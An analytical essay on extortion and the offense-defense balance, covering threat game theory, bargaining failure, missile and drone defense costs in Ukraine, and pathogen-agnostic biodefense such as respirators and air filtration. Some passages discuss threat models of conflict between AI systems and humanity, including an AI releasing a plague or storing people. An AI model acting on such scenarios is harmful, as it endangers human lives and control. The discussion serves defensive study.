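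For example, suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of damage and has a 50% chance of success (q) while the defender knows nothing about the weapon. If the defender thinks there is only a 5% chance that the weapon exists, the threat is worth 25. Demonstrating the weapon would remove the doubt but let the defender cut q to 1%. The threat would then be worth 10, so the threatener does better not to demonstrate the weapon. If the defender were slow and could only cut q to 40%, a demonstration would raise the value of the threat from 25 to 400.

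This agrees with Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, which covers long peacetime rivalries between states. It concludes that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could potentially duplicate it and if the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. A dominant defender would presumably respond fast, which should make weaker actors reluctant to show what they have. But duplication may become easier. A group that could design ten different pathogens could hand over one to prove it could make the other nine.

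Green and Long also suggest revealing what a weapon does while using deception to hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that stealth aircraft were real and apparently fed it false information about the technology. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The forty could try something similar, but they would have to fool an opponent far more capable than themselves.

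The problem of proof protects the defender only against weapons that depend on secrecy. As Green and Long note, a new tank or missile still works after the enemy learns about it. The same would be true of a pathogen that spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. A demonstration might also create new threats by showing other groups that the weapon is feasible. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the related risk that technology spreads when states reveal what they can do.

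### Paying once and refusing always

Paying 1,000 to avoid losing a billion looks cheap, but it encourages others to attempt extortion. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* models this as a multi-period game among firms that criminals may breach, in which a firm that pays the ransom raises the chance of future attacks on itself and the other firms.

Suppose each payment attracts an average of m further threats of the same kind, while a refusal attracts none. If m is less than 1, a defender that always pays a demand of x will pay x/(1 − m) in total, on average. With m at 0.9, paying a demand for 1,000 leads to average total payments of 10,000. A defender that would lose 1,000 on average by refusing should then pay no more than 100. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, so the defender should refuse every demand.

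Refusing a threatener's demands is harder for many separate victims than for a single defender. Von Csefalvay's *Ransomware attacks as n-person prisoner's dilemmas* argues that refusing to pay would stop ransomware only if virtually all victims did it, because an attack costs criminals so little that a few payers keep them in business. A dominant defender that decided for everyone would avoid this problem, unless cities, companies or families could pay in secret.

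A policy of refusal works by making threats unprofitable, but only if threateners believe the defender will refuse. The policy doesn't change qD, and threateners will doubt it most when qD is large, since that is when an exception would be most tempting. The defender may then have to suffer an attack to prove that it will refuse. Fearon describes leaders who choose a damaging war over a concession because other states would take the concession as a sign of weakness, and he notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If defenses have already made q very small, a defender can build a reputation for refusing at much less risk.

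Refusal also fails against a threatener that profits from the attack itself. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that criminals who can sell a victim's data may still profit even if the victim has backups or a policy of never paying. A group that could sell its pathogen to someone else after a refusal would be in a similar position.

### What the threatener holds hostage

D measures damage to what the defender values, so it depends on the defender as well as the weapon. The philosopher Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to an AI system. There may also be no AI civilians to threaten. A pathogen gives the forty leverage over an AI only if the AI values people or depends on them.

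An AI that needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would lose something if they died, even if it didn't care about them. Once robots could do that work, threatening to kill people would give no leverage over an indifferent AI, even if nobody had installed any filters. An AI that cared about people would be as vulnerable to the threat as before. Concern for people therefore gives threateners leverage, although people would hardly be safer under an AI that didn't care whether they lived.

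In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an asymmetry between AI systems with different goals. An AI that cares only about paperclips can gain an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague. An AI that tries to do what a particular person wants may need to keep that person alive to learn what they want. An enemy could manipulate the person instead of killing them, and Christiano thinks people would lose much more by isolating themselves from conversation than from physical danger. As an extreme defense, an AI might put people into storage and revive them later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary.

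The asymmetry can also go the other way, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure. A cyberattack on the power supply might matter more to an AI than a plague would. The AI could keep copies of itself in many places with separate power supplies. This would lower D for threats against the AI but would not help a hospital that lost its electricity.

Other threats target the defender's values directly. A group might threaten to create beings on its own land or computers and make them suffer, knowing that the defender objects to suffering wherever it occurs. Christiano uses the term "meddling preferences" for caring about what others do with their own part of the universe. A defender with such preferences can be harmed even if no one attacks its people or machines.

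Filters and secure software don't help against these threats because the attack never has to get past them. In the threat game, q becomes the chance that the group can carry out its cruelty on its own premises, which may be close to 1. If software can suffer at all, the defender could try to limit D by restricting how many computers anyone outside its control may own. It could also inspect every place where somebody might prepare such a threat. Either policy would restrict innocent people's freedom, as a worldwide search for pathogens would. Clifton's surrogate goals would be most useful here, since they are supposed to redirect threats that no physical defense can stop.

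These threats also make conceding the province more dangerous. If the agreement kept the defender's inspectors out, the forty would gain a place to prepare their next threat.

### A small share of resources and a large threat

Christiano mainly asks whether a majority can keep its share of influence over the long-run future. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that a group of humans of similar size can "steal", or copy, any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, by using an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry the humans should end up with 99% of it.

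If this held for a dominant defender, a rival with 1% of the resources could not use threats to get more than its share. It's plausible for ways of acquiring money and other resources, which an AI that works for humans can copy exactly, but much less plausible for destruction. In one of Christiano's own examples, the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority can't copy this threat. He has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but he could imagine it being "a big deal".

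To apply the threat game to this example, suppose the world is worth 100 units and the majority holds 99. The majority would lose 49 units in an even split, so if it were risk-neutral, it would agree only if q were at least 49/99, or about one half. With q at 1%, the minority could extract at most 0.99 units, almost doubling its share. With q at 0.1%, it could extract about 0.1 units. The majority's own threat to destroy the world would be much less credible, because the majority would lose 99 units by carrying it out and the minority only 1.

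A party with a tiny share of the world's resources might also attack without making any demand. If it could kill nearly everyone else in one surprise attack, it could take the rest of the world's resources. The argument from symmetry fails here because nobody would be left to copy its strategy.

Christiano adds that in practice a majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This reply works if the majority can find the minority in time or block its weapon, but whether it can do either is what the offense-defense balance measures, so the reply can't show that the balance favors the defender. Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation that people should act mostly as if it were.

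It seems to him much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, so he is less worried about recklessness, where a party that doesn't mind the destruction of the world takes risks that others avoid. In extortion, though, a reckless group that doesn't mind dying in its own plague can make a more believable threat, which raises r even if the weapon is no better.

### Why bargaining can fail

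If the defender would pay up to qD and the threatener prefers a payment to an attack, some deal is better for both than an attack. Fearon shows that the same is true of war under broad conditions. In his example, two states dispute $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is worth $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each side at least $31. His main explanations for why states still fight are private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, where one side would later have reason to break the deal. He also considers stakes that the parties can't divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems.

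Private information can make an attack likely even when everyone is rational. Suppose the forty don't know how good the defender's filters are. They think it equally likely that the defender would pay up to 500 or only up to 100, and they have bound themselves to attack if it refuses, which would cost them 50. The defender would always accept a demand for 100. It would accept a demand for 500 half the time, so that demand brings in 250 on average, minus an expected 25 for attacking, or 225. The forty therefore demand 500 and accept an even chance of attacking. The defender can't prevent this by announcing that its filters are excellent, because it would make the same announcement if they were poor.

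Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make any real compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so. If the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they would have been less likely to win. The forty would face the same choice with a secret pathogen.

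Goldstein applies Fearon's account to conflict between humans and AI systems, and expects the two sides to disagree more than states do about who would win. They have no earlier wars to learn from, scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and each side may analyze the same evidence differently. Weaker actors would have similar trouble judging a dominant defender. They might threaten it because they underestimated its defenses, and it might face attacks that had almost no chance of success.

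A deal that gives the forty the province runs into the commitment problem. If they hand over their pathogen in exchange, the defender can take the province back, and if they keep the pathogen, they can demand a second province. Goldstein discusses a similar difficulty with bargains that shift power, such as an agreement by AI systems to accept an off-switch.

Improving defenses create a further problem, because a threat worth 500 this year may be worth 1 next year. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how such a decline can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 unit a year, and each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so keeping it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 10% chance from next year on. The winner keeps everything, and a war costs the declining state 0.5, so fighting now is worth 4.5 to it. The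 rising state can offer the whole unit this year, but from next year on it will leave the declining state only about 0.05 a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45 to the declining state, so it fights.

The forty couldn't win a war, so attacking early would gain them nothing in itself. But they would have reason to make their demand before the filters were in place, and to ask for something the defender couldn't take back. A rival state with its own weapons might follow the logic of preventive war more closely and attack a defender before it became dominant. Goldstein is most concerned about sudden jumps in AI capability, since gradual shifts in power may leave rational parties more room to bargain. Building defenses quickly would shorten the dangerous period but make the shift in power more abrupt.

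These models identify conditions under which an attack could happen, but they do not predict when one will. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this objection to Fearon, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any particular war breaks out partly by chance.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply when one side is much stronger, as when people step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. This is true of a dominant defender only if its greater power also brings qD close to zero. People can ignore ants because ants can do them very little harm. If disturbing an ant-hill had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a plague, people would have a reason to leave it alone.

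## Historical cases of defense against cheap or mass-casualty weapons

The United States has been trying since the 1950s to bring the expected damage from nuclear missiles close to zero. Opponents of its plans have argued mainly that an enemy could overcome a missile defense for less than it costs to build.

### Missile defense and Nitze's criterion

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed three tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. The defenses had to be effective, able to survive a direct attack, and "cost-effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow 2022) recounts that Nitze meant by the third test that extra defense had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add offense.

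If one more missile costs an enemy $10 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $30 million, the cost-exchange ratio is three to one against the defender. A defense that stops every missile today will fail once the enemy has bought enough additional missiles, unless the defender keeps spending three times as much as the enemy does.

Some of the most detailed official ratios predate the criterion. In late 1966, Defense Secretary McNamara was considering whether to deploy Nike-X, a system of radars and two kinds of interceptor missile. He estimated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to cancel out each dollar of American defense. The estimate depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack.

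| American deaths the Soviets want to be able to cause | Soviet spending that offsets $1 of American defense |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

The same interceptors would therefore pass Nitze's test against an enemy that required 66 million deaths, but fail it badly against one that required only 22 million. An extortionist usually needs to threaten far less damage than a superpower does, which makes the defender's task harder.

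McNamara also estimated what would happen if the Soviets responded. Without Nike-X, a Soviet first strike might kill 100 million Americans. A version costing about $10 billion would cut deaths to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing, but if they added 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise back to 90 million. He advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack.

He was much more hopeful about defending against weaker attackers. A light system costing about $4 billion might keep American deaths below two million if China attacked with 75 missiles, and possibly at zero if it had no more than 25. He thought it might also "virtually eliminate" nuclear blackmail, by which he meant threats to fire one or a few missiles. This result comes closest to the situation of a dominant defender, since the attacker can't afford to keep adding missiles. But these were projections for an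 unbuilt system, and a threat to kill two million people would still give a blackmailer considerable leverage.

### A ratio that depends on burn time

In the 1980s, supporters of missile defense argued that technology had changed the balance of costs between offense and defense. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose Reagan's program. As an extreme example of the opposite view, it cited a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the defense.

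In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that interceptors in orbit would be cost-effective at the margin. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reused their model with different inputs. An orbiting interceptor has to hit a missile while its engines are burning or very soon afterwards, before it releases its warheads and decoys. At any moment most interceptors are too far away to reach the missile in time, so the defender needs many in orbit for each one within reach.

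Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds between the launch of a Soviet SS-18 and the release of its last warhead. Using data on a space rocket based on the SS-18, Stein and colleagues calculated that the missile's engines burn for only about 250 seconds. They allowed at most another 100 seconds before an interception would come too late to stop most of the warheads.

By a rough calculation, an interceptor that flies at 6 kilometers per second and sets off 30 seconds after the launch can travel 3,420 kilometers before the 600 seconds are up, but only 1,320 kilometers in the case of 250 seconds. The area it can cover shrinks by a factor of nearly seven, so the defender needs about seven times as many interceptors. Another physicist, Richard Garwin, argued in 1990 that an enemy could build missiles that burn for 100 seconds. That would cut the range to 420 kilometers and require about ten times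 as many interceptors again. An attacker can therefore greatly increase the number of interceptors the defender needs by redesigning its missiles, without building any more of them.

In a study of Golden Dome, the missile defense program that President Trump announced in 2025, Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of a system with broadly similar capabilities at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Of this, $743 billion would go on 7,800 interceptors in space, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, or about $95 million each. Even the general in charge of Golden Dome told Congress that using costly interceptors against growing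 numbers of cheaper weapons was "economically untenable" in the long term, according to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*.

Costlow objects that people apply Nitze's criterion only to missile defense. The United States spent about $13 billion on its newest type of aircraft carrier, although an enemy could presumably sink one for far less. He argues that if interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads. He also points out that the criterion assumes an enemy able and willing to spend more on offense.

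A dominant defender has good reason to accept this objection, since forty people don't have the money to exploit a bad cost ratio. Nitze's criterion matters again if there are very many attackers, or if a cheap design change, such as a faster-burning missile, might defeat the whole defense at once.

### Attack drones and interceptors

In Ukraine the cost-exchange ratio has changed several times in two years. Russia's Shahed drones, originally an Iranian design, explode on arrival. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts their cost at $35,000 each. About 90% of those that Russia launched up to December 2024 failed to reach a target, so each hit cost Russia about $350,000. Each hit with its most cost-effective missile cost around $1 million.

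A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. Each time Ukraine fires one at a Shahed, it spends about 85 times what the drone cost Russia, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). That ratio applies only to Patriots. Ukraine also uses machine guns and jamming, and CSIS did not think the data were good enough to calculate an average. Interceptor supply is also a limit. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

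Ukraine responded with a small drone that chases the Shahed and rams it or explodes beside it. Ukraine built 100,000 of these interceptors in 2025, at $3,000 to $5,000 each. In February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. Even if every sortie had used up an interceptor, the interceptors would have cost at most about $21,000 per kill, less than a Shahed. This figure leaves out the radars and crews, and some of the targets were probably foam and plywood decoys, but the cost ratio is still far better than 85 to 1.

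Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Russia then moved to jet-powered models that fly at 500 to 600 kilometers per hour, about three times as fast as the old ones. The newest model, the Geran-5, costs an estimated $115,000. On September 28, President Zelensky admitted that Ukraine was shooting down only 57% of the jet-powered drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026).

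The interception rate has risen since. It was 66% for October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and 77.4% for the week of November 22 to 28, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Dividing the price of a drone by the share that gets through gives roughly what Russia pays for each one that does.

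| Period | Type of drone | Assumed price | Share stopped | Cost per drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | Propeller | $35,000 | 90% | $350,000 |
| May 2026 | Propeller | $35,000 | 95% | $700,000 |
| Late September 2026 | Jet | $115,000 | 57% | about $267,000 |
| October 2026 | Jet | $115,000 | 66% | about $338,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Jet | $115,000 | 77.4% | about $509,000 |

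On these figures, Ukraine's cheap interceptors doubled the price of a successful attack. Russia then brought the price below its original level by switching to a drone that costs over three times as much, and Ukraine has since reversed much of that drop. The exact numbers are unreliable because the older jets are probably cheaper than the Geran-5 and nearly all the data come from Ukrainian officials. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) warns that these officials have a stake in the war, although photographs and videos of wreckage support the general picture.

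Nobody has published what Ukraine now pays to stop a jet-powered drone. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) credits the recovery to interceptor drones, but this is an inference. Ukraine's General Staff says fighter aircraft, which are expensive to fly, also play a significant role, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. There is good evidence that cheap interceptors reversed the cost ratio against slow drones, but no comparable evidence yet for jet-powered ones.

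Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, says in the Hindustan Times' *Russia Is Churning Out Smart, Cheap New Weapons Faster Than Ukraine* that Ukraine was unprepared for the use of jet-powered drones in large numbers, despite long-standing signs that Russia was working on them. Even a defender that designed the right interceptor immediately would still have had to build thousands of them in time.

Drones also do harm without hitting anything. Ukraine's economy minister claims that air raid alerts cost the country $45 million for every hour that businesses stop work. An attacker could therefore keep some leverage even over a defender that shot down every drone, as long as people still had to take shelter each time. In May, roughly 375 drones got through despite a 95% interception rate. A country can survive that many small warheads in a month, but not if they were nuclear.

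### Biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo is the historical group most like the forty people with a pathogen. It was a Japanese sect that wanted to kill on a large scale and had money and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people in and around Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died, and the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. But its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

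The biological attacks failed because the sect's biologists were not good enough at a difficult task. Defense played no part, since the authorities did not recognize them as biological attacks until later, and neither did restraint, since the sect carried the attacks out. Defense did play some part in limiting the harm from the subway attack. After a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, the sect destroyed most of its supply, and it later used a hastily made and impure batch, which made the attack less deadly. But the sect attacked partly because it expected a police raid, so suspicion may also have caused the attack.

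The Soviet Union had far more resources, and its biological weapons program was the largest known. Shulman (2020), in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, finds that the program worked overwhelmingly on diseases that could not cause a pandemic. The few exceptions either had low fatality rates or, like smallpox, had a vaccine. The program did try to produce deadly pandemic pathogens, but failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s.

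Defense, technical difficulty and restraint each apply to a different part of the Soviet case. The vaccine limited the harm smallpox could do. Technical difficulty explains why the program had no deadlier pandemic weapon. Restraint can explain only why the Soviet government never started a war with the weapons it had, and even there it is hard to separate from fear of nuclear retaliation or of the disease spreading back to Soviet cities.

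Technical difficulty is the least reassuring of the three, because it lasts only until somebody solves the problem. Shulman adds that dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories disturbingly often. He thinks that if a future program succeeded where the Soviet one failed, an accidental release might be more likely than a deliberate attack. A defender could then suffer a pandemic from a weapon built only to make threats. For the long run, he puts his hope in defenses that work against any pathogen, such as physical barriers, though whether those can do enough is partly an engineering question.

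### Whether the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues that new technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance by much. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and sequencing a human genome about a million times cheaper, but neither cyberattacks nor biological attacks have overwhelmed the world. The share of people who die in war each year has fluctuated since 1400 with almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft.

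The biological part of this evidence is weak. If Aum and the Soviet Union failed because the work was too hard for them, the small number of attacks doesn't show that defenders kept pace with attackers. Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability of the offense-defense balance is that every attacker is also a defender, since a state that invades its neighbors must then defend what it has taken. This makes sense for states, but it doesn't carry over to a group of forty people in hiding, who have almost nothing to defend.

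His second argument is that defenders adapt. Accurate rifles made it much easier to kill a president, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. In general, if a new weapon threatens something worth $10 billion and a defense costs $1 billion, the defender will buy the defense, so the weapon will cost the defender at most $1 billion. The same reasoning limits extortion, because a defender who can remove the threat for $1 billion shouldn't pay a $2 billion ransom. This limit holds only if such a defense exists and the defender can install it before the deadline.

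Ukraine's interceptors are a good example of the adaptation Tabarrok has in mind. His own example is less comforting, because much of the stricter protection came after a rifleman killed President Kennedy in an open car in 1963. Defenders who adapt after a disaster can keep the long-run average stable, but this doesn't help if they can't recover from the first disaster.

O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, responds to the first argument by saying that deaths in war don't measure the balance. The balance depends on the particular attacker, defender and objective, and a strong defense can even raise the death toll by making wars longer, as in the First World War. This seems right, and deaths are an even worse measure for extortion. When a threat succeeds, the victim gives in and nobody dies, so the most effective threats don't appear in a graph of deaths.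 Nobody has killed anyone with a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments have taken nuclear threats very seriously.

O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage is enough. Many societies disappeared because a stronger one conquered them, and it didn't help them that the conqueror later had to defend itself. He is worried about an AI attacking humanity, whereas here the AI is the defender. His point about timing still applies, because the forty could act before the filters are in place.

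Third, he argues that an attacker may not have to fear its own weapon. An AI that no longer needed human labor could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself. This matters less with human attackers, who can usually catch a disease they release.

Finally, O'Keefe observes that the worst wars have become deadlier. On the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but several in each later century did. One reader answered that wars in the 1600s may have been just as destructive for the countries that fought them. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the world total. On this view, wars kill a larger share of the world because more of the world now fights at the same time. That would weaken the case that weapons have become deadlier, but it would do little to reassure a dominant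 defender, which also has to worry about harm that reaches everyone at once.

The historical record also can't show how likely it was that a new weapon would kill everyone, because any surviving historian would find no such event in it. This limit applies only to shifts that leave no survivors. Survivors would certainly have noticed a weapon that killed a third of humanity, and O'Keefe says that even the worst conflicts killed barely more than 1%.

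The absence of such partial catastrophes is limited evidence that the risk is low. If each century since 1400 had carried a 10% chance of one, the chance of six centuries passing without any would still be about 53%. The record therefore counts against very high risks but provides little evidence about moderate ones.

### Defenders without a decisive lead

None of the defenders in these cases was much more intelligent than its attackers. American and Soviet engineers were roughly equal in ability, so each side could work out how to beat what the other had built. Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's. Japan came closest to being a dominant defender because it had vastly more resources than Aum, but it failed to notice several biological attacks on Tokyo. A far more capable defender might have noticed them, though perhaps only by watching its citizens more closely than Japan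 did.

Few past attackers could threaten everyone at once. The nuclear superpowers came closest, but each had a strong reason not to attack because it had its own country to lose. Aum Shinrikyo had no such reason, but its weapons could kill only a small number of people. No defender has yet faced a group with both Aum's aims and a weapon as destructive as a superpower's arsenal.

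## Engineering calculations for defense against engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen might one day give a small group a weapon of that kind. Shulman argued in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* that the danger could be temporary, because defense could gain a lasting advantage over any pathogen. Cheap sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, would reveal a new pathogen early. Physical barriers and sterilization would keep it away from people, and robots would do the jobs that had become too dangerous. With these defenses in place, he suggested, the risk of a biological catastrophe could stay close to zero for as long as civilization lasted.

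Part of Shulman's evidence came from Vò, an Italian town that tested all its residents for Covid-19 in 2020. The share infected fell from 3% to 0.3% in ten days, halving about every three days, and later reached zero. Shulman thought many countries would probably have enough sequencing capacity by 2050 to monitor continuously for new pathogens. They might also monitor single buildings by sampling the water that condenses in the air conditioning.

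If testing and isolation were not enough, people could live and work in buildings modeled on the highest-safety laboratories, where staff wear pressurized suits and powerful filters clean the air. Shulman put the cost of such a laboratory at $700 to $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of housing in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, giving eight billion people 100 square feet each, roughly his figure for housing in India, would cost $800 trillion, about seven years of current world output. He expected mass production to cut the price severalfold. Even so, he guessed that only some rich countries could manage it with today's technology, and only with years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War. Advanced AI and robots could change this by making the world many times richer.

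### A plan in four parts

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has turned similar ideas into a plan with deadlines and budgets. Its "four pillars" are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. His team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe, according to his interview with 80,000 Hours. He estimates that the first three pillars could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

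Masks and hardened buildings are *pathogen-agnostic defenses*, which work even if nobody knows what the pathogen is. The usual alternative is to list the dangerous pathogens and prepare a vaccine or drug for each. This suits natural diseases, but an attacker can choose something that isn't on the list or alter something that is, as Soviet scientists did when they made plague resistant to antibiotics. An engineered pathogen still has to get into somebody's body, and a filter captures particles because of their size and motion, regardless of the biology of the microbes inside.

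Inhalation is the hardest route of infection to block, because the lungs have a large surface area and people must breathe constantly. Rich countries have nearly eliminated epidemics spread by dirty water but still suffer pandemics of respiratory disease. If masks and filters could block this route, a dominant defender could protect against a vast number of possible attacks with one defense, instead of needing a separate one for each.

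Medical countermeasures can come only after somebody has identified the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie suspects that in theory they could work against any biological weapon, but he leaves the question open. Research on them can also help attackers. In Shulman's illustration, a technology with a 60% chance of some benefit and a 40% chance of equal harm has an expected value of only a fifth of that benefit. He considers barriers and sequencing much safer in this respect, because developing them doesn't require working out in detail how each possible attack would succeed.

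### What masks can do

A mask's *protection factor* is how many times fewer hazardous particles a person breathes in when wearing it, so a mask with a factor of 100 lets through 1% of them. The table gives Snyder-Beattie's estimates.

| Type of protection | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
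| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator (a reusable rubbery half-mask with replaceable filters) | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator, in which a fan supplies filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

Snyder-Beattie recommends elastomeric respirators, which people can use for six months without changing the filters and store for more than ten years. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear respirators that filter air in both directions, and each respirator cuts exposure by a factor of 100, the combined reduction is 100 × 100, or 10,000. He thinks this might stop transmission between people even for the worst possible pathogen, because a person can breathe out only a limited amount of infectious material.

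In a common simple model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the average number of infectious doses a person inhales. An unprotected worker who inhales ten doses a day from an infected colleague is almost certain to be infected. If only the worker wears a mask that cuts exposure by a factor of 100, the chance is about 10% a day. If both wear one, it falls to 0.1% a day, or about 16% over six months of daily exposure. The second mask is therefore essential against a pathogen this contagious, but even two masks are not quite enough for people who spend months together.

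Many reusable respirators release the wearer's breath through an unfiltered valve, so the calculation for two masks would not hold for them. Newer models address this, according to *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, but all of them need fit testing, and users have to learn when and how to clean them.

Protection factors measured in workplaces are lower than those in the table. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration assigns half-face respirators a factor of only 10, as CIDRAP's *Wear a respirator, not a cloth or surgical mask* explains. This figure is deliberately conservative. At least 95% of workers in the underlying studies achieved it, and most presumably did better. If both people got only 10, the combined factor would be 100 instead of 10,000. For powered respirators, *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable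 Dust* cites a Japanese study of several occupations that found factors between 16 and 993, with an average of 117. Measurements during aircraft painting exceeded 1,000, and one exceeded 54,000. Few such studies exist, and the wide range suggests that protection depends heavily on the type of work and the fit of the mask.

Taking masks off matters even more. If two people wear masks for 95% of their time together and both take them off to eat for the other 5%, nearly all of the exposure happens during meals, and the combined factor drops from 10,000 to about 20. If they eat in turns, so that one of them is always wearing a mask, it drops only to about 900. A safe place to eat would improve the factor of 20, while better masks would barely change it.

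Snyder-Beattie's target for the United States is 30 million elastomeric respirators for less than $500 million, or about $17 each. He also uses a price of $50, at which $500 million would buy only ten million. Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running range from 12 to 45 million, so ten million respirators would not cover even the lowest estimate. His target therefore depends on a price well below $50. Some manufacturers outside the United States claim to sell such respirators for less than $5, but these would be useful only if they fit.

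A dominant defender could afford a respirator for every person on Earth whether each one cost $17 or $50. Even at $50, the total would be $400 billion, about a third of one percent of a year's world output.

### Cleaning the air in buildings

People also need places where they can take their masks off. If ventilation and other processes remove b room volumes of contaminated air per hour, and a cleaner removes another c, the average concentration of a pathogen in the room falls by a factor of

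(b + c) / b

If b is 2, a cleaner that adds two air changes per hour halves the concentration. Reducing it a hundredfold, as an elastomeric respirator might do for one person, would require adding 198 air changes per hour.

This helps explain the disappointing results of the largest relevant trial, reported in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable air filters or to carry on as usual. Among 1,158 residents, those with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for those without. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The filters are therefore unlikely to have halved infections, but they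 could have reduced them by a quarter.

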